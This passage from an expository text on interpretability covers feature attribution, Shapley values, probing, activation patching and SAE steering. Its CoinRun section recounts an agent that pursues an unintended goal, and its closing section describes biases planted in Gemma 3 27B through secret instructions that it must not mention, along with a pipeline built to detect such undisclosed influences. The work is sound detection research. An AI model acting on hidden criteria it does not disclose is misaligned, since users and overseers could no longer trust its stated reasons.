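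The forest does respond to the second feature in the empty regions, so permutation accurately describes its behaviour there. But permutation is misleading about the forest's behaviour on ordinary inputs and about the process that generated the data, which is what Hooker and Mentch compare it with.

One of their alternatives is to draw the new values from those that are plausible given the other features. In the wildlife photographs, a photograph with trees gets snow with probability 0.9, and one without trees gets it with probability 0.1. The edited photographs are then as realistic as the originals, but the test is much weaker, as it was when the new ground under the wolf came only from wolf photographs. For the network that uses only snow, shuffling snow freely changes half of the outputs, while redrawing snow to suit the trees changes only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them. If snow and trees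 always agreed, redrawing would change none, and the measured importance of the only cue the network uses would be zero.

An experimenter who changes one cue alone may create impossible inputs, and the network's behaviour on those may be weak evidence of how it behaves on real ones. Changing the correlated cues together keeps the inputs realistic, but the experimenter can then no longer attribute a change in the output to one cue.

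Hooker and Mentch's other alternatives train a new model without the feature, or with a scrambled version of it. In their simulations, these methods agreed with the realistic redrawing and also gave correlated features less importance than their weights would suggest. The most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain, because the importance of a pair can't be worked out from single-feature measures. But as described earlier, the result of retraining is no longer about the original model.

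In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also call free shuffling flawed because it forces models to extrapolate, and they propose several restricted versions.

### Changing one concept in a text

The same dilemma arises in experiments on language models. Matton and colleagues' *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether a model's explanations of its answers match the concepts that influence those answers. The paper uses a language model to list the concepts in a question, changes them one at a time and estimates each concept's effect on the answers.

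*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing one concept at a time misses interactions and, when concepts are correlated, can produce texts that make no sense. One of its examples is a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In the original, the car can swerve into a concrete barrier and kill its four passengers, all male athletes. In the edited version, the car still hits the barrier, but the four athletes who die are crossing the road on a red signal. A model's answer to the edited version may show little more than how it handles a muddled story.

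Their own method uses real cases instead of edits. They took records from tables about patients, employees and bank customers, among others, and turned each record into a short description. They then paired records that differed in at most two features. A table of real patients contains no pregnant men, so the pairs are plausible, and two features can change together. (The dilemmas about cars came from a generator, because there was no table of real ones.)

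Comparing pairs of records suits Mayne and colleagues' purpose of testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question, but it is less suitable for measuring reliance. If two patients differ in age and blood pressure and the model gives them different diagnoses, the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. If two features always vary together in the records, no pair will differ in only one of them. For questions that didn't come from a table, Mayne and colleagues used a version of Matton and colleagues' method and instructed a strong language model to make sure the edited questions described possible situations.

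### Two kinds of Shapley value

Researchers who use Shapley values have argued about the same choice for years. To compute a Shapley value over every combination of cues, they need an output for inputs in which only some cues are known. The conditional version averages the output over the real inputs that share the known cues. The interventional version fixes the known cues and draws the others from the whole dataset, whether or not they fit the known ones.

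Take the network that uses only snow, and a photograph with both snow and trees.

| Known cues | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 |
| Trees | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

We get the Shapley value for trees by adding trees first in one order and second in the other, and averaging the two changes:

$$\text{conditional: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.2$$

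$$\text{interventional: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0$$

The conditional version gives snow a value of 0.3, and the other version gives it 0.5. The conditional version therefore gives trees two fifths of the credit, although the network ignores them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an even simpler example, in which the two cues always agree. For a photograph with both cues, the conditional version gives each of them 0.25.

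Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so we should ask what happens when we set one input and leave the others alone. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for applications in risk management. They objected that the interventional version evaluates the model on points that never occur in the data, which can give strongly correlated features implausibly large values.

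*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any particular model.

For the loans, they trained a linear model to predict defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

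The genetic test is more informative. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model trained on this data tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the model had left out.

In another example, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four facts about a person, none of which was body-mass index. The conditional version still gave body-mass index some importance. They point out that this can be useful when a model isn't given a sensitive feature, such as race, but depends on other features that stand in for it.

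An ablation study tests what a network relies on, so the interventional version is the closer match, and Chen and colleagues also prefer it for most work on explaining models. Its drawback is the impossible inputs it creates. The conditional version has a practical drawback too, because it requires estimating how every subset of features predicts the rest. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over which version to use as ongoing.

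Neither version replaces a factorial design. If "unknown" means "absent", each cue has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both the "snow or trees" network and the "snow and trees" network. The outputs for the four combinations of cues distinguish the two networks, but averaging loses that information.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this loss of information can be total. Their main theorem covers methods that give each feature a number and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, each feature gets the number its own function would get alone.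 SHAP, the most widely used way of computing Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

Suppose a user wants to know from such a number whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Let specificity be the probability of correctly answering "no" when they don't, and sensitivity the probability of correctly answering "yes" when they do, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that for every possible way of reading the number,

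$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. By completeness, the feature's attribution must equal the output for this input minus the average output. If both are 0.6, the attribution is 0, whether the output is flat around this input or drops steeply as soon as the feature changes, with higher values elsewhere keeping the average at 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build a pair of models with the same attribution for any two behaviours the user wants to distinguish.

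The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values further away. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple bent line or surface elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do but linear models can't. The theorem holds even for independent features. In a separate result that does depend on correlation, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own number fails even for very simple functions if there is one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

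Since the theorem concerns the least favourable model, SHAP might still work on the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether the attributions showed which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction a feature had to change to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so those results are weaker evidence about larger cues such as a hospital tag.

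The theorem doesn't apply to changing the feature and looking at the output, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But the number of queries this takes can grow quickly with the number of features. Suppose the user wants to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five queries are enough to detect this over 90% of the time for one feature. For ten features together, they put the number at roughly 20,000.

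### When the cues never come apart

The snow and the trees disagreed in ten photographs out of 100. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied two cues that never disagreed during training. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They trained a network, called an agent, to choose the character's moves, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

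The agent became good at this. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Nothing in training could have prevented this. Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. For every sequence of moves τ in every training level,

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

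Training changes the network only through the rewards, so a designer who wanted an agent that runs to the right would have got the same agent. Training or testing on more levels of the same kind wouldn't help, because both accounts predict the same behaviour there. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as how easy each is to learn. Langosco and colleagues think moving right was easier.

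Only a level with the coin elsewhere can distinguish the two accounts. Such a level is off-distribution, so the agent could fail there just because it is confused. But a confused agent would die or get stuck, and this one usually finished the level, which makes the result much more convincing than a drop in score alone.

The score can also be misleading because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

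A few training levels in which the cues disagree can greatly change which cue the agent relies on. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But there is no general rule for how much disagreement a network needs. In a similar game, an agent searching a maze for cheese kept relying on where the cheese usually was until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

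Moving the coin ruled out one explanation but left others. The agent might have been heading for the wall, which was also at the right-hand end of every level. So the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. The researchers could run this test because they had thought of the wall as a possible target. The agent also started on the left in every level, so "move right" and "move away from the start" still predict the same behaviour in both tests.

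## If a unit responds to a cue, does the network use that cue?

An experimenter with access to a network's internals can also look for cues by recording the activations of its units. One unit might have a high activation for photographs with snow and a low one for all others. Calling it a snow detector and concluding that the network's output depends partly on snow involves three claims that need separate evidence. In what follows, h(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and f(x; h ← v) is the network's output when the experimenter sets that activation to v.

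| Claim | In symbols | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to the cue | h(x) ≠ h(x without c) | Change the cue, record the unit |
| The output depends on the unit | f(x) ≠ f(x; h ← v) | Change the unit, record the output |
| The output depends on the cue | f(x) ≠ f(x without c) | Change the cue, record the output |

A network relies on a cue if its output depends on that cue. Recording a unit's response to the cue gives evidence only that the network encodes the cue, meaning that its activations contain information about the cue, whether or not the output depends on it. Even if the output also depends on that unit, it may not depend on the cue.

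### A unit that cancels a cue

Here is a network with two units and two input properties, s and c:

$$h_1 = s + c, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2 = s$$

Suppose the network estimates how pale an animal's fur is (s), and c is the extra brightness from sunlight. Fur looks brighter in a photograph if it is pale or if the sun is out, so h₁ mixes the two. The other unit, h₂, measures only the sunlight, and subtracting it leaves the fur. For an animal with s = 2, the values are:

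| | Dull day (c = 0) | Sunny day (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Output with h₂ set to 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both units respond to sunlight, and removing h₂ changes the output whenever the sun is out. But the intact network gives the same output whether or not the sun is out. An experimenter who recorded h₂ and then removed it would get two positive results and might wrongly conclude that the network's estimate depends on sunlight.

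Calculus shows why testing one unit isn't enough. If all the information passes through one layer of units, then for small changes the effect of a cue on the output is a sum over that layer:

$$\frac{df}{dc} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{dc} = (1)(1) + (-1)(1) = 0$$

Each term multiplies how strongly the output depends on a unit by how strongly that unit responds to the cue. An experimenter who tests only h₂ finds the −1 term but misses the +1 term that cancels it.

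The network needs h₂ to get the fur right on sunny days, because h₂ keeps sunlight from affecting the output. One could call this using sunlight, but it is the opposite of relying on it. If h₂ is removed, the output starts to depend on sunlight.

The same thing happens in statistical models of brain scans. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a model that uses the activity in two voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) to predict which of two kinds of picture a person is looking at. One voxel carries information about the picture mixed with noise, and the other carries only noise. Because the noise in the two voxels is correlated, the model gives the noise-only voxel a large negative weight to cancel noise in the other. Anyone who treats the weights as a map of where the brain stores information about the picture will wrongly conclude that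 the noise-only voxel contains some.

Even without cancellation, a unit's response to a cue may not affect the output. Suppose snow raises a unit's activation from 0.1 to 0.2, but the next layer reacts only to values above 0.5. Adding or removing snow then has no effect on the output through this unit, even though the unit responds to snow and forcing its activation to 0.9 changes the output.

### When the response reflects something else

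The unit may not respond to the named cue at all. In the wildlife collection from the previous section, where snow and pine trees are either both present or both absent in 90% of the photographs, a unit that responds only to snow looks like a fairly good tree detector.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give a measure that separates the two cases. They call a response sensitive to a property if it carries information about it. Let H(trees) be the uncertainty about whether a photograph has trees, and I(trees; h) the amount by which knowing the unit's activation reduces that uncertainty. For the snow unit,

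$$\frac{I(\text{trees}; h)}{H(\text{trees})} \approx 0.53, \qquad \frac{I(\text{trees}; h \mid \text{snow})}{H(\text{trees} \mid \text{snow})} = 0$$

The unit seems moderately sensitive to trees, but that sensitivity disappears when we hold snow constant. The experimenter has to think of snow to run this check. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness, and nobody can tell the two apart without ripe green apples.

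Suppose the experimenter has identified the right cue. The unit's activation may now track both the cue and the network's answer without influencing the answer. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show this with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first would change the second:

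$$X_2 \leftarrow X_1 \rightarrow R$$

Suppose unit X₁ detects snow, and unit X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁ that no later part of the network receives. Both units' activations vary with the network's answer, but only setting X₁ changes it. The data give some evidence of this difference, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about the answer. In a brain, X₁ may be a cell that nobody recorded, so this check isn't available. Weichwald and colleagues therefore conclude that brain activity that varies with a later response is only a potential cause of it.

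They also rule out activity as a cause of the response if the two don't vary together. This rule assumes that two variables are independent only when the arrows in the graph require it, and the fur network violates that assumption. Its unit h₂ varies with sunlight, while the output varies with fur. If sunlight and fur are unrelated, h₂ and the output are unrelated too, yet setting h₂ changes the output. Such an exact balance would be a coincidence in many natural systems, but training can produce it because it rewards the network for judging fur correctly in any light.

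### Properties that the task does not need

Researchers usually look for encoded cues with a probe, as Sutariya and Petersen did when they predicted race from a network's activations. Many have taken an accurate probe as evidence that the network uses the cue for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this inference by training networks on a task for which the cue was useless.

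The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the roughly 393,000 training pairs in MultiNLI, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Since tense is the same in every pair, it can't help a network choose among the three answers. They also trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze both networks and trained a probe on each to tell past from present tense in other sentences. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. They repeated the procedure with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

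These are the probe accuracies for one of their networks, which processes each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

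The probes detected tense almost equally well whether or not tense could have helped with the task. Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word. These came from an earlier model trained on a large amount of text, and such embeddings already contain grammatical information. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the accuracy of the tense probe on a network trained with all the ordinary pairs fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That accuracy was still above chance, and holding tense constant still made almost no difference (63.1%, against 63.8% for an equally large sample of ordinary pairs).

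The researchers sorted the sentences by automatic rules, which agreed with an existing set of tense labels about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. When they made the network smaller, it did the task as well as before but the probe became less accurate, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information they don't need.

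These results don't prove that the network trained on ordinary pairs ignores tense. They show that we can't tell from a probe accuracy of 83% whether it does, because we would see the same accuracy either way. Ravichander and colleagues think a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. The output can't depend on information that the activations don't contain, although a simple probe may also fail because the information is there in a form too complicated for it to detect.

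### Race in networks trained to find disease

Gichoya and colleagues' work on X-rays left open whether networks that diagnose disease use information about race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gichoya's team could also predict race from a disease network's activations, even when race and disease were weakly correlated. The team concluded that such networks risk using race as an unintended cue.

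To run the test, researchers freeze a trained disease network, replace its final layer, and train only the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues call this SPLIT ("supervised prediction layer information test") and argue it can't show that the network uses information about race to predict disease. They distinguish three ways two tasks can be related. In the table, x₁ and x₂ are properties of the image, and the formulas are invented examples of each relationship.

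| Scenario | Disease score | Race score | Can a new layer predict race? | Does the disease score vary with race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate features | x₁ | x₂, which the disease network doesn't compute | No | No |
| B: same features, combined differently | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Yes | No |
| C: same features, combined alike | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Yes | Yes |

In scenario B, raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 changes the race score by 2 and leaves the disease score unchanged. The fur network is another example, since a new final layer could recover the sunlight perfectly by returning h₂. SPLIT gives a positive result in both B and C, so even a perfect score doesn't distinguish them. Glocker and colleagues compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test that detects every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

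They then applied SPLIT to networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. One had learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and another had random connection strengths and no training. They compared these with two disease networks, one trained on X-rays of all patients and one trained on White patients only. These are the AUCs on CheXpert, where 0.5 is chance:

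| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random, untrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network that had never processed an X-ray did as well as one trained to diagnose them. A new layer can therefore reach an AUC of about 0.78 using any good general-purpose set of image features, so the score isn't specific to networks trained for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen also used probes to measure racial information in disease networks, so the same caution applies to their results. The comparison removes one piece of evidence that disease networks use racial information, but it doesn't show that they don't use it.

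In another test, Glocker and colleagues trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together, reasoning that if race helps with diagnosis, learning the two together should improve it. The network's AUC for disease hardly changed (0.86, against 0.87 for the ordinary network, on both conditions they studied in CheXpert). This might only mean that the ordinary network had already learned to encode race. They argue that SPLIT should then have predicted race from the ordinary network about as well as the joint network did, but its AUC was 0.17 lower on average. That is a good argument against a strong encoding of race, but a network could still make some use of a weak one.

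They also used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations of the final hidden layer vary most. In the ordinary disease network, the direction of greatest variation separated healthy patients from ill ones and showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. These directions are perpendicular by construction, so the pattern looks like scenario B. The outputs were less reassuring, because statistical tests showed that the ordinary network's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients.

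The network's accuracy also differed between racial groups. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients so that these groups were balanced and similar in age and in the prevalence of each disease. On CheXpert, the groups then no longer differed in how often the network correctly identified healthy patients. But it still detected only 72% of pleural effusion cases among Black patients, compared with 78% among White patients and 80% among Asian patients.

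They report no strong evidence that the networks use race, and warn that they may have missed weak connections. This seems fair. The gap for pleural effusion could come from the network's use of race, from mislabelled training images, or from having fewer Black patients to learn from. These tests can't distinguish between those explanations because none of the tests intervenes on the cue or the activations.

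Nobody knows how to edit race out of an X-ray, so it is easier to intervene on the network's last hidden layer. Before the network converts it to a probability, the disease score is w · h plus a constant, where h is that layer's activations and w is their weights. Shifting the activations by d therefore changes the score by exactly w · d. In the formulas above, w is (1, 1), so a shift along the race direction changes the score by 0 in scenario B, where that direction is (1, −1), and by 2 in scenario C, where it is (1, 1). Choosing d is difficult because a probe's weights, an obvious candidate, may include units that only cancel something, as the noise-only voxel showed.

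### What a latent responds to and what it promotes

Researchers often study a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to reconstruct them as a combination of a few latents, drawn from a large learned set. They usually label a latent by the text that activates it most, then assume that strengthening it will push the output towards that topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured separately what a latent responds to and what output it promotes.

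Both of their scores use a list of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each latent. To make the list, they multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the network itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Call this list ℓ. For the input score, they collect sentences that strongly activate the latent and take the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens,

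$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the network the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly amplify the latent. They find the token from ℓ that now ranks highest among the network's predictions, and combine its probability p with its rank r in the vocabulary of |V| tokens:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

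If amplification raises a listed token from almost nothing to the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

They computed both scores for 100 latents from each layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Only a few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair" and an input score of zero.

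The "primary" latent does affect the output. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A low output score shows only that the latent doesn't promote the words on its own list; the output may still depend on it. The score is the relevant test for someone who wants to make the model write about a topic, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses a word in its input. After "primary", the next word is more likely to be "school" than another "primary", so a latent that detects "primary" can be useful for prediction without promoting that word.

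The output scores did help with steering, which means changing activations to push the output towards a chosen concept. Without selecting latents, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Using only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. This measure somewhat favours the method because the same token list defines the output score. A separate benchmark, AxBench, also rates the text's fluency and how well it follows the user's instructions.

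| AxBench steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, published earlier by AxBench's creators | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents by output score improves steering two- to threefold. Compared with the published scores, the gain is about that size or a little larger. But their rerun without selection also did better than the published version, perhaps because it used different instructions. Compared with that rerun, selection improved steering by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Choosing latents by what they promote still works better than choosing them by what activates them, but by less than the reported two- to threefold.

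### Changing the cue and the unit together

A stronger test uses the same cue, the same unit and the same input throughout. It is a form of what researchers call activation patching. For the wolf classifier and a suspected snow unit, it has three steps:

1. Run the network on a photograph of a wolf on snow and record the score.
2. Replace the snow with grass, run the network again, and record both the score and the unit's activation.
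3. Run the network on the snow photograph once more, but force the unit to the value it had on grass, and see how much of the snow's effect disappears.

Write x₀ for the photograph without the cue. The share of the cue's effect that passes through the unit is

$$\text{share} = \frac{f(x) - f\big(x;\, h \leftarrow h(x_0)\big)}{f(x) - f(x_0)}$$

Suppose the network scores the wolf 0.90 on snow and 0.40 on grass, so the snow raises the score by 0.50. Forcing the unit to its grass value lowers the score on snow to 0.60, a drop of 0.30. So 60% of the snow's effect passes through the unit, and the other 40% reaches the output by other routes.

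Setting the unit to its grass value, the value it takes when grass replaces the snow, is better than setting it to zero. If the unit responds to both snow and the shape of a muzzle, setting it to zero removes both responses, and the experimenter can't tell which one mattered. Setting it to the grass value removes only the response to snow, provided that the edit changed nothing else. If the grass also darkened the picture, the grass value includes the unit's response to the darkness.

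In the fur network, the denominator is zero because sunlight has no effect on the output. The network therefore does not rely on sunlight. On the sunny day, forcing h₁ to its dull-day value lowers the output from 2 to 1, and forcing h₂ to its dull-day value raises it to 3. Forcing both leaves it at 2, because the two units' effects are equal and opposite.

### Backup routes

The test can miss a unit that matters if another unit does the same job. Suppose two units both detect snow and the next layer takes the larger of their activations. Forcing either one to its grass value changes nothing, because the other still signals snow, so each unit's share is 0%, but forcing both gives 100%. This is the "snow or trees" problem from the previous section, with units in place of parts of the input. Testing units in groups leads to the same growth in the number of combinations.

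It also helps to run the test in reverse, where the experimenter starts from the grass photograph and forces one unit to the value it had on snow. In this network, the score then rises to its level on the snow photograph, which shows that the unit can affect the answer even though the network doesn't need it.

Experiments on monkeys have produced a similar pair of results. Neurons in area LIP, in the parietal cortex, change their activity as a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, and for years LIP was a leading candidate for where the decision takes place. Katz and colleagues (2016) inactivated these neurons and found that the monkeys' choices were largely unaffected. Yet stimulating neurons in the same area changes how quickly a monkey reports a particular direction, according to Pohl and colleagues' review. LIP may influence the decision even though other areas can do without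 it, or the stimulation may spread to areas that matter more. Pohl and colleagues also cite studies of area MT, which responds to the direction of motion, and there both kinds of experiment found an effect. Stimulating MT neurons shifted the direction that monkeys reported, and damage to the area impaired their perception of motion.

### Activations that no input would produce

Forcing a unit to a new value can also create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. On the snow photograph, one unit has its grass value while hundreds of others still respond to snow. The grass value is realistic because it comes from a real run, but the combination may not be, and later layers may react to the mismatch. A grey block in a photograph causes the same problem. To help measure this effect, the experimenter can again use a sham intervention, forcing the unit to the value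 it had on a different photograph of a wolf on snow. If the procedure itself is harmless, the score should hardly change.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used controls of this kind in language models. They asked whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, involves the same internal concepts as its direct answer to the same question. They recorded which SAE latents were active at the answer in both cases, removed the shared ones from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

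Removing shared latents often lowered the probability considerably. Removing equal numbers of random latents that were active in the direct run but not shared had almost no effect, including in a control that also matched the overall size of the change. So the drop wasn't just the result of disturbing the network, although removing a latent completely may still disturb it more than setting the latent to a value from a real run would.

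The results also show that recordings alone reveal little about what an answer depends on. Across five models and four sets of questions, Wang and colleagues compared how similar the latent activations were in the two runs with how much the answer depended on the shared latents. When the similarity was above its median, the effect of removing the shared latents was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated. Their experiment is strong evidence that the answers depend on the shared latents, but it doesn't test whether a particular cue in the question acts through them, because the researchers changed the latents and not the questions.

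## Can the guessing be automated or avoided?

The experiments so far all tested a cue that somebody had already thought of. Researchers have tried three ways to find cues without relying on the experimenter's guesses: asking a language model to propose them, looking for candidates among the network's units, and constructing new inputs that trigger a chosen output to see what those inputs contain. All three methods can find cues that a person would have missed, but each depends on a choice that limits what it can find.

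### Asking a language model

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, the paper whose paired edits appeared in the first section, also automates the candidate list. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven language models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 applications) and admitting students to a university (1,500 applications). Their pipeline has five steps:

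1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's decisions, and lists concepts that might influence a decision. It also writes the editing instructions for each concept.
3. A language model carries out these edits, and another discards concepts whose edits change more than the concept itself.
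4. The tested model decides on both versions of each input, and McNemar's test checks whether the concept made a difference.
5. A language model reads the tested model's written reasoning and drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses.

Let n₊ be the number of inputs accepted only with the concept and n₋ the number accepted only without it, out of n inputs in all. The effect size is

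$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

If the concept makes no difference, a flipped decision is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the decision flips for 50 of 1,000 résumés, 35 times in favour of the version with the concept and 15 times against it. The effect size is 2 percentage points, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone is 0.0066.

That would be convincing if the experimenter had tested only one concept. But someone who tests 80 concepts that make no difference should expect about four results with probabilities below the usual limit of 0.05. The pipeline therefore divides the limit by the number of concepts, which gives 0.000625 for 80. The 35–15 split no longer counts, but a 40–10 split (with a probability of about 0.00002) would. Testing more concepts covers more cues but makes each one harder to detect.

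The pipeline found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand, here always in favour of women and minority applicants. It also found three cues that the earlier manual work had not covered:

| Cue | Task | Models affected | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | +4.0 points |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 to +4.8 points |
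| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | +3.3 and +4.4 points |

Step 5 removes any cue discussed openly in the models' reasoning, so these are not the cues with the largest effects. In one hiring test, giving the candidate an address in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised acceptance by 20 points. The pipeline dropped this cue because location always appeared in the model's reasoning. That suits the researchers' search for hidden influences, but measuring reliance requires keeping such cues.

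Proposing concepts was easier than editing them cleanly. The language model proposed 647 concepts for the three tasks. After removing duplicates, the pipeline rejected 42% of the rest because of poor edits (65% in the hiring task). It never tested these concepts, so a model could rely on any of them without the pipeline detecting it. Some imperfect edits probably also got through. One edit meant to add Spanish ability said the candidate was "experienced in bilingual education", which changes their work experience as well as their language skills.

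To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 biases in Gemma 3 27B, using secret instructions to favour or reject loan applicants because of some concept without mentioning it. The pipeline detected 34 of them (85%). It missed the other six because step 5 wrongly counted the concept as one the model had cited. But they took all 20 planted concepts from the list that the pipeline had already produced for this task, so the 85% measures how well the later steps work once the right concept is on the list, not how often it gets onto the list. A test of discovery would need biases chosen by someone who hadn't seen the list.

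The pipeline's results also varied between runs. In five runs on the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

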